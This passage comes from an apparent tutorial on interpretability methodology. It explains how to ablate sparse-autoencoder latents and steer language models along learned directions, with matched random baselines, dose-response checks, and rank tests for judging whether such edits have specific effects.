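The choice of method also changed which components looked most important. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the reference, because changing only the names keeps the replacement value consistent with the rest of the sentence. The rank correlation with that reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These results are for whole heads and blocks, whose outputs are seldom zero, so the differences may be smaller for sparse latents. An experimenter can check this by repeating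 the ablation with a second replacement value.

### Comparing with matched random latents

Removing almost any set of active latents changes the output somewhat. To test whether the selected latents are special, researchers also remove random latents, which must be comparable to the selected ones.

Latents drawn at random from the autoencoder are a poor baseline because they may be much less active than the selected ones. Suppose a selected latent is active on 200 of every 1,000 tokens, with an average value of 8 on those tokens, while a random latent is active on one token in 1,000 with a value of 0.5. If both decoder directions have length 1, ablation subtracts a total length of 1,600 per 1,000 tokens for the selected latent and 0.5 for the random one. Ablating the selected latent would probably have the larger effect even if it had nothing to do with the behaviour.

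Matching removes this advantage. The experimenter records how often each latent is active and its average value when active. For each selected latent, the experimenter then randomly draws another with similar numbers, and repeats the whole ablation with this random set, using the same prompts and random seeds. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may contain an influential latent by chance.

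The inputs used for matching should resemble the inputs in the test. A latent that is rarely active on ordinary text may be active throughout the behaviour under study, so matching on ordinary text could mean comparing a large edit with a small one.

### Removing latents linked to self-correction

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used such a control in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML, 2026). They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday tasks, such as adding fractions or organising a closet, and used a latent to steer it towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. Occasionally the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued.

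A separate language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. A response counted as a successful self-correction if it had at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses from the models tested had a second attempt.

To find latents involved in self-correction, the team took Llama's unsteered answers to 38 prompts and shuffled them so that each prompt was paired with a wrong answer. A contrastive search between the correct and shuffled pairs gave 26 latents. They then repeated the steering experiment with all 26 set to zero, and again with three sets of 26 random latents matched for frequency and magnitude.

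| Condition | Responses | Average score of first attempt | More than one attempt | Successful self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents removed | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Matched random latents removed (three sets pooled) | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected latents reduced successful self-correction by about a quarter. If we treat the responses as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is roughly 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The small rise with random latents could be due to chance. The first-attempt score hardly changed, which suggests the edit did not make the model worse at answering in general.

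The matching is imperfect because the team measured frequency and magnitude on unsteered responses but ablated the latents during steering. The selected latents were on average 4.4 times as active in the off-topic passages before a self-correction as in responses without one. Unless the random latents also became more active, the edits to the selected latents were larger in the passages that matter most. The pooled figure also does not show how much the three random sets differed from one another.

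The team had used the same 38 prompts to find the latents, so they repeated the test on 20 new prompts from subjects such as biology and history. They report a reduction of 30 to 45 per cent on the new prompts. That range fits two subsets of the latents that they removed separately, but removing all 26 lowered the self-correction rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 24 per cent. With about 239 responses in each condition, these rates correspond to 12 and 9 self-corrections. With a difference of only three responses, we can't tell whether the effect carries over to new prompts.

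The role of the 26 latents is also somewhat uncertain. Eighteen were more active on shuffled pairs and eight on correct ones, though many differences were close to zero. Some of the latents' labels refer to document formatting or expressions of hesitation. Because the judge counted only explicit restarts, removing the latents might suppress phrases such as "wait" without affecting the model's ability to return to the topic. McKenzie and colleagues claim that removing the set reduces explicit self-correction, but they do not claim to have found a mechanism for detecting errors.

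About three quarters of the self-corrections remained after the ablation. These latents may have a minor role, but an ablation can also have a small effect for several other reasons.

### Latents that are never active

The simplest reason an ablation can leave the output unchanged is that the latent was already at zero. Bal's (2026) preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how this can happen in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other 10. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations. A well-trained one keeps the 4 largest latent values on each input, and a deliberately poor one keeps 13.

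For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the feature's true direction, ignoring sign. Bal then fed the network inputs that contained only that feature and removed the matched latent. In the poor autoencoder, the ablation had exactly zero effect for 17 of the 22 features. In each case, the matched latent was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature, so the edit subtracted nothing. In the well-trained autoencoder, this happened for 2 of the 22.

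The abstract overstates this result. The 17 are 77 per cent of all 22 matches, good and bad, but the abstract describes them as 77 per cent of the features that pass a common standard for a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. When Bal retrained both autoencoders with a more reproducible procedure, 18 matches in the poor one passed the standard and 3 of those were never active. The well-trained one again had 2.

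Those two had nearly perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder learned a single latent for each pair. A latent's value cannot be negative, so it is active for only one feature of the pair, and removing it does nothing to the other. But pushing the activation backwards along the same decoder direction raised the network's output for that other feature and barely affected anything else. Ablation alone would have suggested that the direction was useless for controlling the output.

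It is unclear how common this is in real language models. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, and only 7 had a matching latent, even with the standard lowered to 0.5. One of those 7 latents was never active on prompts about its concept. An ablation result is hard to interpret without counting how often the latent is active at the edited positions, which takes one run of the encoder.

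### Other components can make up for the loss

Removing an active latent may have little effect on the output, because another latent in the same layer carries the same information, or because attention heads in earlier layers have copied that information to other token positions, which an edit at a single position does not change. In either case, the model may normally use the latent but produce much the same output without it.

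Later layers can also respond to the ablation. Suppose a latent adds 2 to a logit difference, and a later attention head adds 1.5 only when the latent is missing. Removing the latent then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. If we hold the later head at its value from the normal run, the drop is the full 2, so the head compensates for 1.5 of the latent's effect.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied this compensation in individual attention heads in 2024. Some compensation occurs without a special backup component, because transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before each layer uses it. Removing one contribution can therefore increase the relative weight of the others.

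An ablation's effect may also look small because of what the experimenter measures. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a latent in Gemma 3 that is specific to French. Ablating it suppressed the model's French output but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Testing only comprehension would have missed the effect, and testing only writing might have led the experimenter to conclude that the model no longer knew French.

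### A large effect may be general damage

A large ablation effect still has to be shown to be specific to the behaviour under study. Removing a feature that many computations share can disrupt other behaviours as well, and an unnatural replacement value can do the same through spoofing.

Damage is especially misleading when the result is a prediction gap, such as Che and Li's gap between the refusal rates for unknown and known names. If an ablation reduced every answer to nonsense, a judge might record no refusals for either group. The gap would close completely without showing how the model tells known names from unknown ones. An experimenter should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

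Another check is whether outputs that should stay the same do so. McKenzie and colleagues checked the score of the first attempt, and the French experiment checked comprehension and MMLU. Bal divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation changed the intended output about as much as it changed the others on average. In the retrained toy autoencoders, the median ratio was 134 for the good autoencoder and 68 for the poor one. This ratio is rarely as easy to calculate for real models, because we do not know in advance which outputs should stay the same.

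Ablating matched random latents also helps, because it shows how much damage an edit of that size usually does. It cannot rule out every form of general damage, because a selected latent might matter to many behaviours at once. Ablating that latent would then have a larger effect than ablating the random ones, even if it had no special connection to the behaviour being tested.

### Ablating thousands of latents one at a time

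In the preprint *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied zero ablation on a much larger scale. They surveyed 3.9 million latents in public autoencoders for six models and ablated about 26,600 of them. They chose latents that seem to stand for a single token because the expected effect is clear: removing the latent should lower its token's logit.

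To select the features, the team compared each latent's decoder direction with the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They kept a latent if its direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They then ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each selected latent's contribution wherever it was active, and averaged the change in its token's logit. For comparison, they ablated random latents from the same autoencoder whose average value when active was within a factor of two of the selected latent's.

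Testing many latents or layers raises the risk of false positives. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 208 tests of ineffective latents would produce about ten significant results by chance. Cho and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a related test for individual latents that lets researchers keep adding pairs of normal and ablated runs and stop at any point without invalidating the result.

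After the correction, ablating the selected latents lowered their token's logit more than ablating the controls did in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. But most of the effects were small. Latents for content nouns made up about half of the total, and removing one lowered its token's logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, that reduces the odds of the token by about 6 per cent. Removal changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction for only 13 per cent of these latents. Removing latents for numbers had larger effects, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average.

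Part of the result may come from how the latents were selected. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute logits, so a decoder direction that resembles a token's embedding also tends to raise that token's logit. Removing that direction should lower the logit, especially in the last layers. To check this, Cho and colleagues compared the selected latents with others that were similarly aligned with the embeddings, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

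The effect also depended on the layer. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But ablations in the early layers caused about seven times as much total disruption to the token predictions read from subsequent layers. A latent in an early layer can therefore have widespread effects inside the network while barely changing the one logit being measured.

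Cho and colleagues also looked for redundancy within a layer. They used the logit lens to rank the tokens that the edited activation would predict at that same layer, and counted how often the latent's token stayed within twice its original rank. The token stayed within that limit for 96 to 98 per cent of latents in the autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and for 62 to 71 per cent in most of those for Gemma. They interpret the higher figures as a sign that other latents carry the same information, but a latent that contributes little to begin with would give the same result. This readout also cannot detect the Hydra effect, because it involves no later layers.

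The paper attributes the difference to how researchers trained the autoencoders, but the Llama and Gemma autoencoders also belong to different models. A comparison within Gemma-3-1B is more informative because the model's own computation is the same in both cases. Removing the selected latents had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection, and in 18 of 25 with another type of autoencoder. A latent's lack of effect when removed may therefore reflect how one autoencoder divides up the activations.

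## How steering along a learned direction is done and measured

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation, whereas steering adds to it. The experimenter chooses a direction v, multiplies it by a coefficient α, and adds the result while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer and token position, and h′ is the edited activation that the later layers run on. The coefficient sets the size of the edit, and a negative coefficient reverses its direction. The edit is the same on every input, regardless of the feature's original value.

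Some researchers set a latent to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in the preprint *Steering LLMs?*, using the ablation formula with a large reference value α instead of zero. Setting a latent to 5 raises it on an input where it was 0 but lowers it on one where it was 8, while adding 5 raises it in both cases. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds a fixed amount to avoid this change in direction.

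### Learning a direction

The direction v can be the difference between the mean activations on two sets of texts, the weights of a probe, or the decoder direction of a latent. A probe usually estimates the probability of the concept as 1 / (1 + exp(−v · h − b)), where v is the weight vector and b is a constant.

A fourth method is to optimise v directly. The experimenter collects responses that show the desired behaviour, freezes the model's weights, and uses gradient descent to find the v that makes those responses most probable when added to the model's activations. The loss is −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the response, and P is the model's probability with v added.

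Only direct optimisation uses the steered model's output to learn the direction. The other three methods learn from activations alone, so the direction they find may have little effect on the output, just as a latent with a high contrastive score may.

### Layer, position, dose and sign

Steering toward the same concept can work better in one layer than in another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-of-means directions in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average steering score was 0.322 in layer 20 and 0.158 in layer 31.

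Token position matters because attention can carry an edit from one token to later ones. Shafran and Geva (2026), in the preprint *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give the example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They push the activation along a direction for green and estimate the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". The estimated effect is 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the last word, seven tokens later. Some experiments steer only at the last token of the prompt, while others steer at every token, including those the model generates, which makes many more edits at the same coefficient.

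The length of an edit is the coefficient α times the length of v. A coefficient of 5 therefore moves an activation of length 100 by 5 if v has length 1, but by 100 if v has length 20. To account for this, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the normalised distance between the original and edited activations. Wu and colleagues scale all but one of their learned directions to length 1, then multiply each by the highest value observed for its concept and by a steering factor. At a factor of 1, the edit is as strong as the strongest example of the concept in their data.

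When a learned direction is a difference of means, the order of subtraction determines its sign. Some other methods, such as principal component analysis, leave the sign undetermined. Principal component analysis finds the line along which activations vary most, but moving either way along that line could correspond to more of the concept.

Trying many layers, positions and doses and reporting only the best result exaggerates the effect, just as choosing the best latent does. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each concept, chose one using five instructions, and measured its effect on five others. This removes the bias, although a choice based on five instructions is noisy.

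### What a dose-response curve should show

An effect measured at a single steering coefficient is hard to interpret, so it is better to measure the output over a range of coefficients on both sides of zero. Near zero, the plot of output against coefficient should be almost straight, with a slope equal to the average of v · ∇Y, the gradient prediction. Further from zero, the curve may flatten or reverse direction as the model's text deteriorates.

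If the direction controls the behaviour, reversing it should usually have the opposite effect. Suppose a model refuses 40 per cent of prompts without steering, 60 per cent at α = 4 and 50 per cent at α = −4. The positive dose raises refusals by 20 points, which looks impressive until we notice that the negative dose raises them too. We can separate the two parts of the effect:

- Part that depends on the sign: (60 − 50) / 2 = 5 points
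- Part that does not: (60 + 50) / 2 − 40 = 15 points

So three quarters of the increase at α = 4 comes from an effect that occurs whichever way we push, such as general disruption. The calculation is less useful when the behaviour is already near its minimum or maximum. For example, a model that refuses 1 per cent of prompts has almost no room to refuse fewer, so a logit difference would be a better measure.

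Averages can also hide opposite effects on different inputs. Duan measures consistency by recording how steering changes every token's logit on each input, then computing the cosine similarity between those changes and the average changes across inputs. A value near 1 means that steering shifts the logits in much the same way on every input. For behaviours that are either present or absent, counting how many inputs gained the behaviour and how many lost it is enough.

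Text quality should be plotted against dose separately from the concept's prominence, because a curve for the concept alone would miss much of the damage. Wu and colleagues found that, with every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the dose rose. In the later layers the concept became steadily more prominent at larger doses, but in the earlier layers it became more prominent and then less so. Bhalla and colleagues asked a language model to rate coherence, and also measured perplexity, which is high when another model assigns the text a low probability. In their experiments, steering often made the text less coherent and worked less well than asking for the topic in the prompt.

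Shafran and Geva's results suggest why strong effects and fluent text are hard to combine. They rescaled a judge's fluency ratings to a 0–1 scale. At doses that kept the average at 0.8 or above, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Moderate steering therefore mostly raised the probability of words that the model might have used anyway. In two of the four models, moving much probability to other tokens required doses that made the text noticeably less fluent.

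Steering can also affect computations unrelated to the concept. Duan measures this spread by counting the latents in a later layer that change by more than 0.05 and dividing by the size of the change in the logits. In four small and medium-sized models, properties of a latent measured before steering, such as how close its decoder direction is to others, partly predicted the spread and the consistency of the effect. But the best predictors differed between models, and choosing latents by these predictions clearly improved both measures on new text only in GPT-2 small. A change in other latents does not necessarily harm any ability, so an experimenter has to test unrelated skills at the same dose to find out whether it does.

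### Autoencoder latents and simpler directions in AxBench

AxBench compares methods for learning a direction by testing them on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that express them. They trained the supervised methods on 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

For the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the edit was in place. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The detection test measures how well the same method recognises the concept in new text. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a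 higher value than a randomly chosen text without it.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by detection on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
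| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Directly optimised vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference of means steered better than autoencoder latents, but both were far behind prompting. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce the desired responses, had the best score of any direction. Optimising for the output can therefore work, despite the result for the directly optimised vector.

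The concepts came from automatically written labels for the autoencoders' own latents, so a latent with a wrong label would fail the test even if it steered well towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the base model to steer the instruction-tuned model.

Later work shows that some latents steer much better than these averages. Arad and colleagues raised steering scores by keeping only latents with a high output score. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how often each latent was active in the tagged posts, discarded latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.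 On several sites, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

The scores in this comparison come from different sets of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA and difference-of-means scores from AxBench instead of measuring them on their own concepts. Their tags are simpler than many AxBench labels, and prompting also scored higher with them. They also write that AxBench used one dose for all latents, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing a dose for each concept. The dose is unlikely to explain the improvement, because 100 random latents with their original labels scored about as low in the new experiments as in AxBench.

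The later results show that well-chosen latents can steer better than the average AxBench score suggests, but not that they steer better than a difference of means for the same concept.

### Why a good classifier may steer badly

In AxBench, probes and differences of means were almost equally good at detection, but probes scored less than half as high as differences of means at steering. One reason is that a probe can use part of the activation to cancel noise.

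Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (c + n, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is an unrelated quantity that varies widely. If n has the same average in both sets of texts, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the concept's own direction. The first coordinate alone is a poor classifier because n obscures c. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers c exactly, since (c + n) − n = c. But steering by adding (1, −1) to the activation raises c by 2 and also lowers the unrelated n by 1. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for steering with a latent's decoder direction instead of its encoder weights.

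A probe may also rely on directions that later layers mostly ignore. Shafran and Geva make this precise by measuring how a small push changes the total probability of the tokens that express a concept:

change in concept probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here Jv lists how fast each token's logit changes as we move along v, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The symbols σₚ and Corrₚ stand for a standard deviation and a correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The formula has three factors:

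- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and capacity is zero.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is small when q is close to 0 or 1.
- Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), is positive when the push favours the concept's tokens and negative when it favours others.

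Suppose a push raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 0.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The formula then reduces to 0.5 × q(1 − q). If the concept's probability is 20 per cent, the push adds about 8 percentage points, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the push adds only about 0.05 percentage points.

Shafran and Geva tested difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts in four models, using 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Alignment depends heavily on the passage. When they applied the best direction for a concept in one passage to another passage, its alignment was at most about 40 per cent of that of the direction computed for the new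 passage. A single fixed direction will therefore work well on some inputs and badly on others.

To improve the probes, they then restricted each one to combinations of the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for its concept and layer. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, so the original probes had gained a little accuracy from directions with little influence on the output. The median steering score rose by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama.

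The experiment supports the idea that ordinary probes steer badly partly because they rely on low-capacity directions. The restricted probes are less impressive as a practical method, because they often only matched a difference of means, which needs no gradients and is much easier to compute.

### A correctness signal that does not improve reasoning

Even a stable and easily decoded direction may be useless for steering. In the preprint *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles. For instance, the model might have to reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. One solution is 10 × 50 − 75, but multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end. The model writes out its steps and can go back to an earlier one.

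Probes predicted whether the model would eventually get the answer right, with a detection score that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The team then steered the model with probe weights, differences of means and directly optimised vectors. They varied the layer, component, token position, steering strength and sign, and chose the settings on separate validation puzzles.

No method helped consistently, whether the direction was added or subtracted. In one comparison on 256 test puzzles, steering with the difference of means corrected five wrong answers and made four right ones wrong, while the directly optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering all 22 attention heads with probe directions corrected three and made seven wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

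These tests cannot rule out a small benefit. For the directly optimised vector, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from roughly −1 to 3 percentage points. A large benefit is unlikely for the settings tested, at least in this very small model. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model went back a step, so a lack of influence on the output does not explain why accuracy showed no clear gain.

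One possible explanation is that the direction records how well the search is going, and changing that record would not supply the missing arithmetic step. Steering along a direction for a topic such as baseball, by contrast, only has to change which words the model produces.

### Whether the vector moves the meaning or the answer label

In the preprint *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector that raises the probability of the desired answer in a multiple-choice test changes the model's judgment or just makes it prefer a particular letter.

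They used NormBank, a dataset in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. While they learned the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. To get a vector from taboo to expected, they took the activation just before the answer in situations where the behaviour is expected, and subtracted the activation at the same point in situations where it is taboo. The vector may represent the judgment "expected", but also being about to write "C".

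To separate these, they kept the vector fixed and changed which meaning each letter stood for. The table gives the average change in log probability in favour of the target over the starting point, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. It covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels.

| Meanings of A / B / C in the test | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the original meaning |
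|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result. Under every other assignment, the vector pushed the choice towards the original letter more than towards the original meaning, and in two cases it pushed against the meaning. The letter effect almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues learned the vector at the end of the description of the situation, before the answer options. They also found the directions in activation space that most affect the choice between letters. The part of the vector along these directions made up only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but retained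 96.3 per cent of the letter effect.

In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and the type of label, however, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On the Social Chemistry 101 dataset, steering favoured the meaning under all five new assignments. The task may not be the only reason the two datasets differ, because Gao and colleagues steered in middle layers on Social Chemistry 101 and in later layers on NormBank, where the effect favouring letters appeared only in the later layers.

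Scoring open-ended answers avoids the problem of answer letters and can lead to a different conclusion than multiple-choice scoring. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

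## Comparing steering with random directions

Like ablation, steering needs a random baseline, because a large edit in almost any direction can change the output. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions at the same layer and token positions. They can choose these directions in several ways, each of which tests a different alternative explanation.

| Baseline | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
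|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Draw a direction uniformly at random and scale it to the learned direction's length | Any edit of this length has the effect |
| Real variation | Draw from a distribution with the covariances of real activations, or combine their main components at random | Any edit along the lines where activations usually vary has the effect |
| Matched disruption | Scale a random direction until it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned one does | Any edit that disrupts the model this much has the effect |
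| Shuffled signs | Swap the labels in randomly chosen pairs of examples and compute the direction again | The examples and the method give such a direction whatever the labels |
| Random latent | Take another decoder direction from the same autoencoder, matched for activity as in an ablation | Any similar latent has the effect |

### Why a direction of equal length is easy to beat

A random direction of equal length is the most common baseline and usually the weakest, because it is almost perpendicular to the learned direction. If the learned direction is the first coordinate axis and r is a random direction of length 1, their cosine similarity is r₁, the first entry of r. The squares of the d entries of r add up to 1 and all have the same average, so r₁² is 1/d on average. The average of r₁ is 0, because r and −r are equally likely, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

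Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a preprint, gives values from 0.014 to 0.018 for three models that generate both text and images. At a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than one random direction in 500,000 has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

The same calculation applies to the gradient of the output. The effect of a small edit is proportional to the cosine between the edit and the gradient, and for random directions in Gemma-2-2B that cosine has a standard deviation of 0.021. A learned direction with a cosine of only 0.1 is 84 degrees away from the direction to which the output is most sensitive, but its effect would still be 4.8 standard deviations above the random average and larger than that of practically every random direction.

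Large edits may not follow this calculation, and a random direction can have a considerable effect. In the preprint *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct while it wrote stories, adding or subtracting the probe's direction at every generated token. For comparison, they added one random direction of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's. GPT-6 Sol labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points. The dose is in standard deviations of the activation's component along the probe direction.

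| Dose | Probe direction added | Probe direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Steering with the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at the smaller dose, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9 to 11.2. Relative to the random direction, subtracting the probe direction lowered the share by 17.8 points and adding it raised the share by 23.7. The probe direction clearly has an effect of its own, but comparing it only with no steering would have overstated the drop and understated the rise.

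Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, which they call a limited control, so we do not know whether others would also have lowered the share. The 100 stories make the estimate for that direction fairly precise, but they do not show how much random directions differ from one another.

A pilot experiment with Gemma-4-31B shows a more serious weakness. Subtracting the probe direction was meant to lower the share of social events, and at a dose of 8 it did, by 13.9 points. But adding the direction also lowered the share, by 11.7 points, and the labelling model flagged 29 of the 30 stories written with the direction subtracted as degenerate. None of the stories written with the random direction were degenerate. A researcher who compared the probe direction with an equally long random direction would therefore have attributed the drop to the probe direction's meaning, although it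 more likely happened because the model could no longer write a story.

### Matching the disruption instead of the length

One solution is to compare directions that disrupt the model equally. A common measure of disruption is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal predictions and its steered ones:

KL = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the normal probability of token a, q(a) is its probability under steering, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if steering leaves every probability unchanged.

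The preprint *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusts the coefficient of every direction, learned or random, until the average divergence on unrelated prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. For a small edit, the divergence is about ½c²F(v), where c is the coefficient and F(v) measures how sensitive the predictions on those prompts are to direction v. Suppose F is 0.2 for a learned direction and 0.002 for a random one. At a coefficient of 1, the learned direction causes a divergence of 0.1 and the random one causes 0.001, so the random direction needs a coefficient of 10 to match.

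Matching in this way makes the baseline harder to beat, but two edits that are equally disruptive on unrelated prompts may still differ in how disruptive they are on the test prompts. A random edit ten times as long may also move the activation much further from its normal values.

### Directions that resemble real activations

Activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and a uniformly random direction lies mostly outside those few. Daniel (2024) measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using about two million tokens. One baseline was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariances as real activations. Steering with this difference changed the model's predictions considerably more than steering with a uniformly random vector of the same length. The difference between two real activations, both unrelated to the current text, had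 only a slightly larger effect than this baseline.

The effect of steering with a random direction depends on how the direction is constructed. An earlier experiment moved the current activation towards a random one, which also subtracts part of the current activation. Daniel found that this changed the predictions more than the difference between two random vectors did. Using it as the baseline for a direction that only adds something would make that direction's effect look too small.

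Randomly chosen autoencoder latents also changed GPT-2's predictions more than uniformly random directions did. They beat the covariance baseline with some autoencoders but not others. So a latent chosen by a contrastive score could beat uniformly random directions even if the score is no better than choosing a latent at random.

Matching covariances can also make the random directions too similar to one another. In Llama and Qwen models, a few entries of the activation are so large that they dominate the covariances. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a preprint, reports that nearly all random directions drawn to match these covariances point along those few entries. This result comes from a test that projects directions onto a subspace, not from a steering experiment, but steering directions drawn from the same distribution would be just as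 similar. The preprint's main remedy is to divide each entry by its standard deviation first.

Another useful comparison is with a structured direction unrelated to the concept. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a preprint, a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.544. Three structured comparison directions of the same length had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect did not depend on having the right vector. A random direction of the same length had an effect of only 0.175, so that comparison alone would have made the vector look specific. In the Llama model, the effect did depend on having the right vector.

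### How many random directions a test needs

Once we have measured the effects of B random directions, a rank test compares them with the learned one. If the learned direction were no different from the random ones, each of the B + 1 directions would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

where m is the number of random directions whose effect is at least as large as the learned direction's. Even if the learned direction beats them all, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1).

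| Random directions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 320 | 0.0031 |

With three random directions, the test cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, no matter how large the learned direction's effect is or how many prompts the experiment uses. With 20, it can reach the threshold only if the learned direction has a larger effect than every random one.

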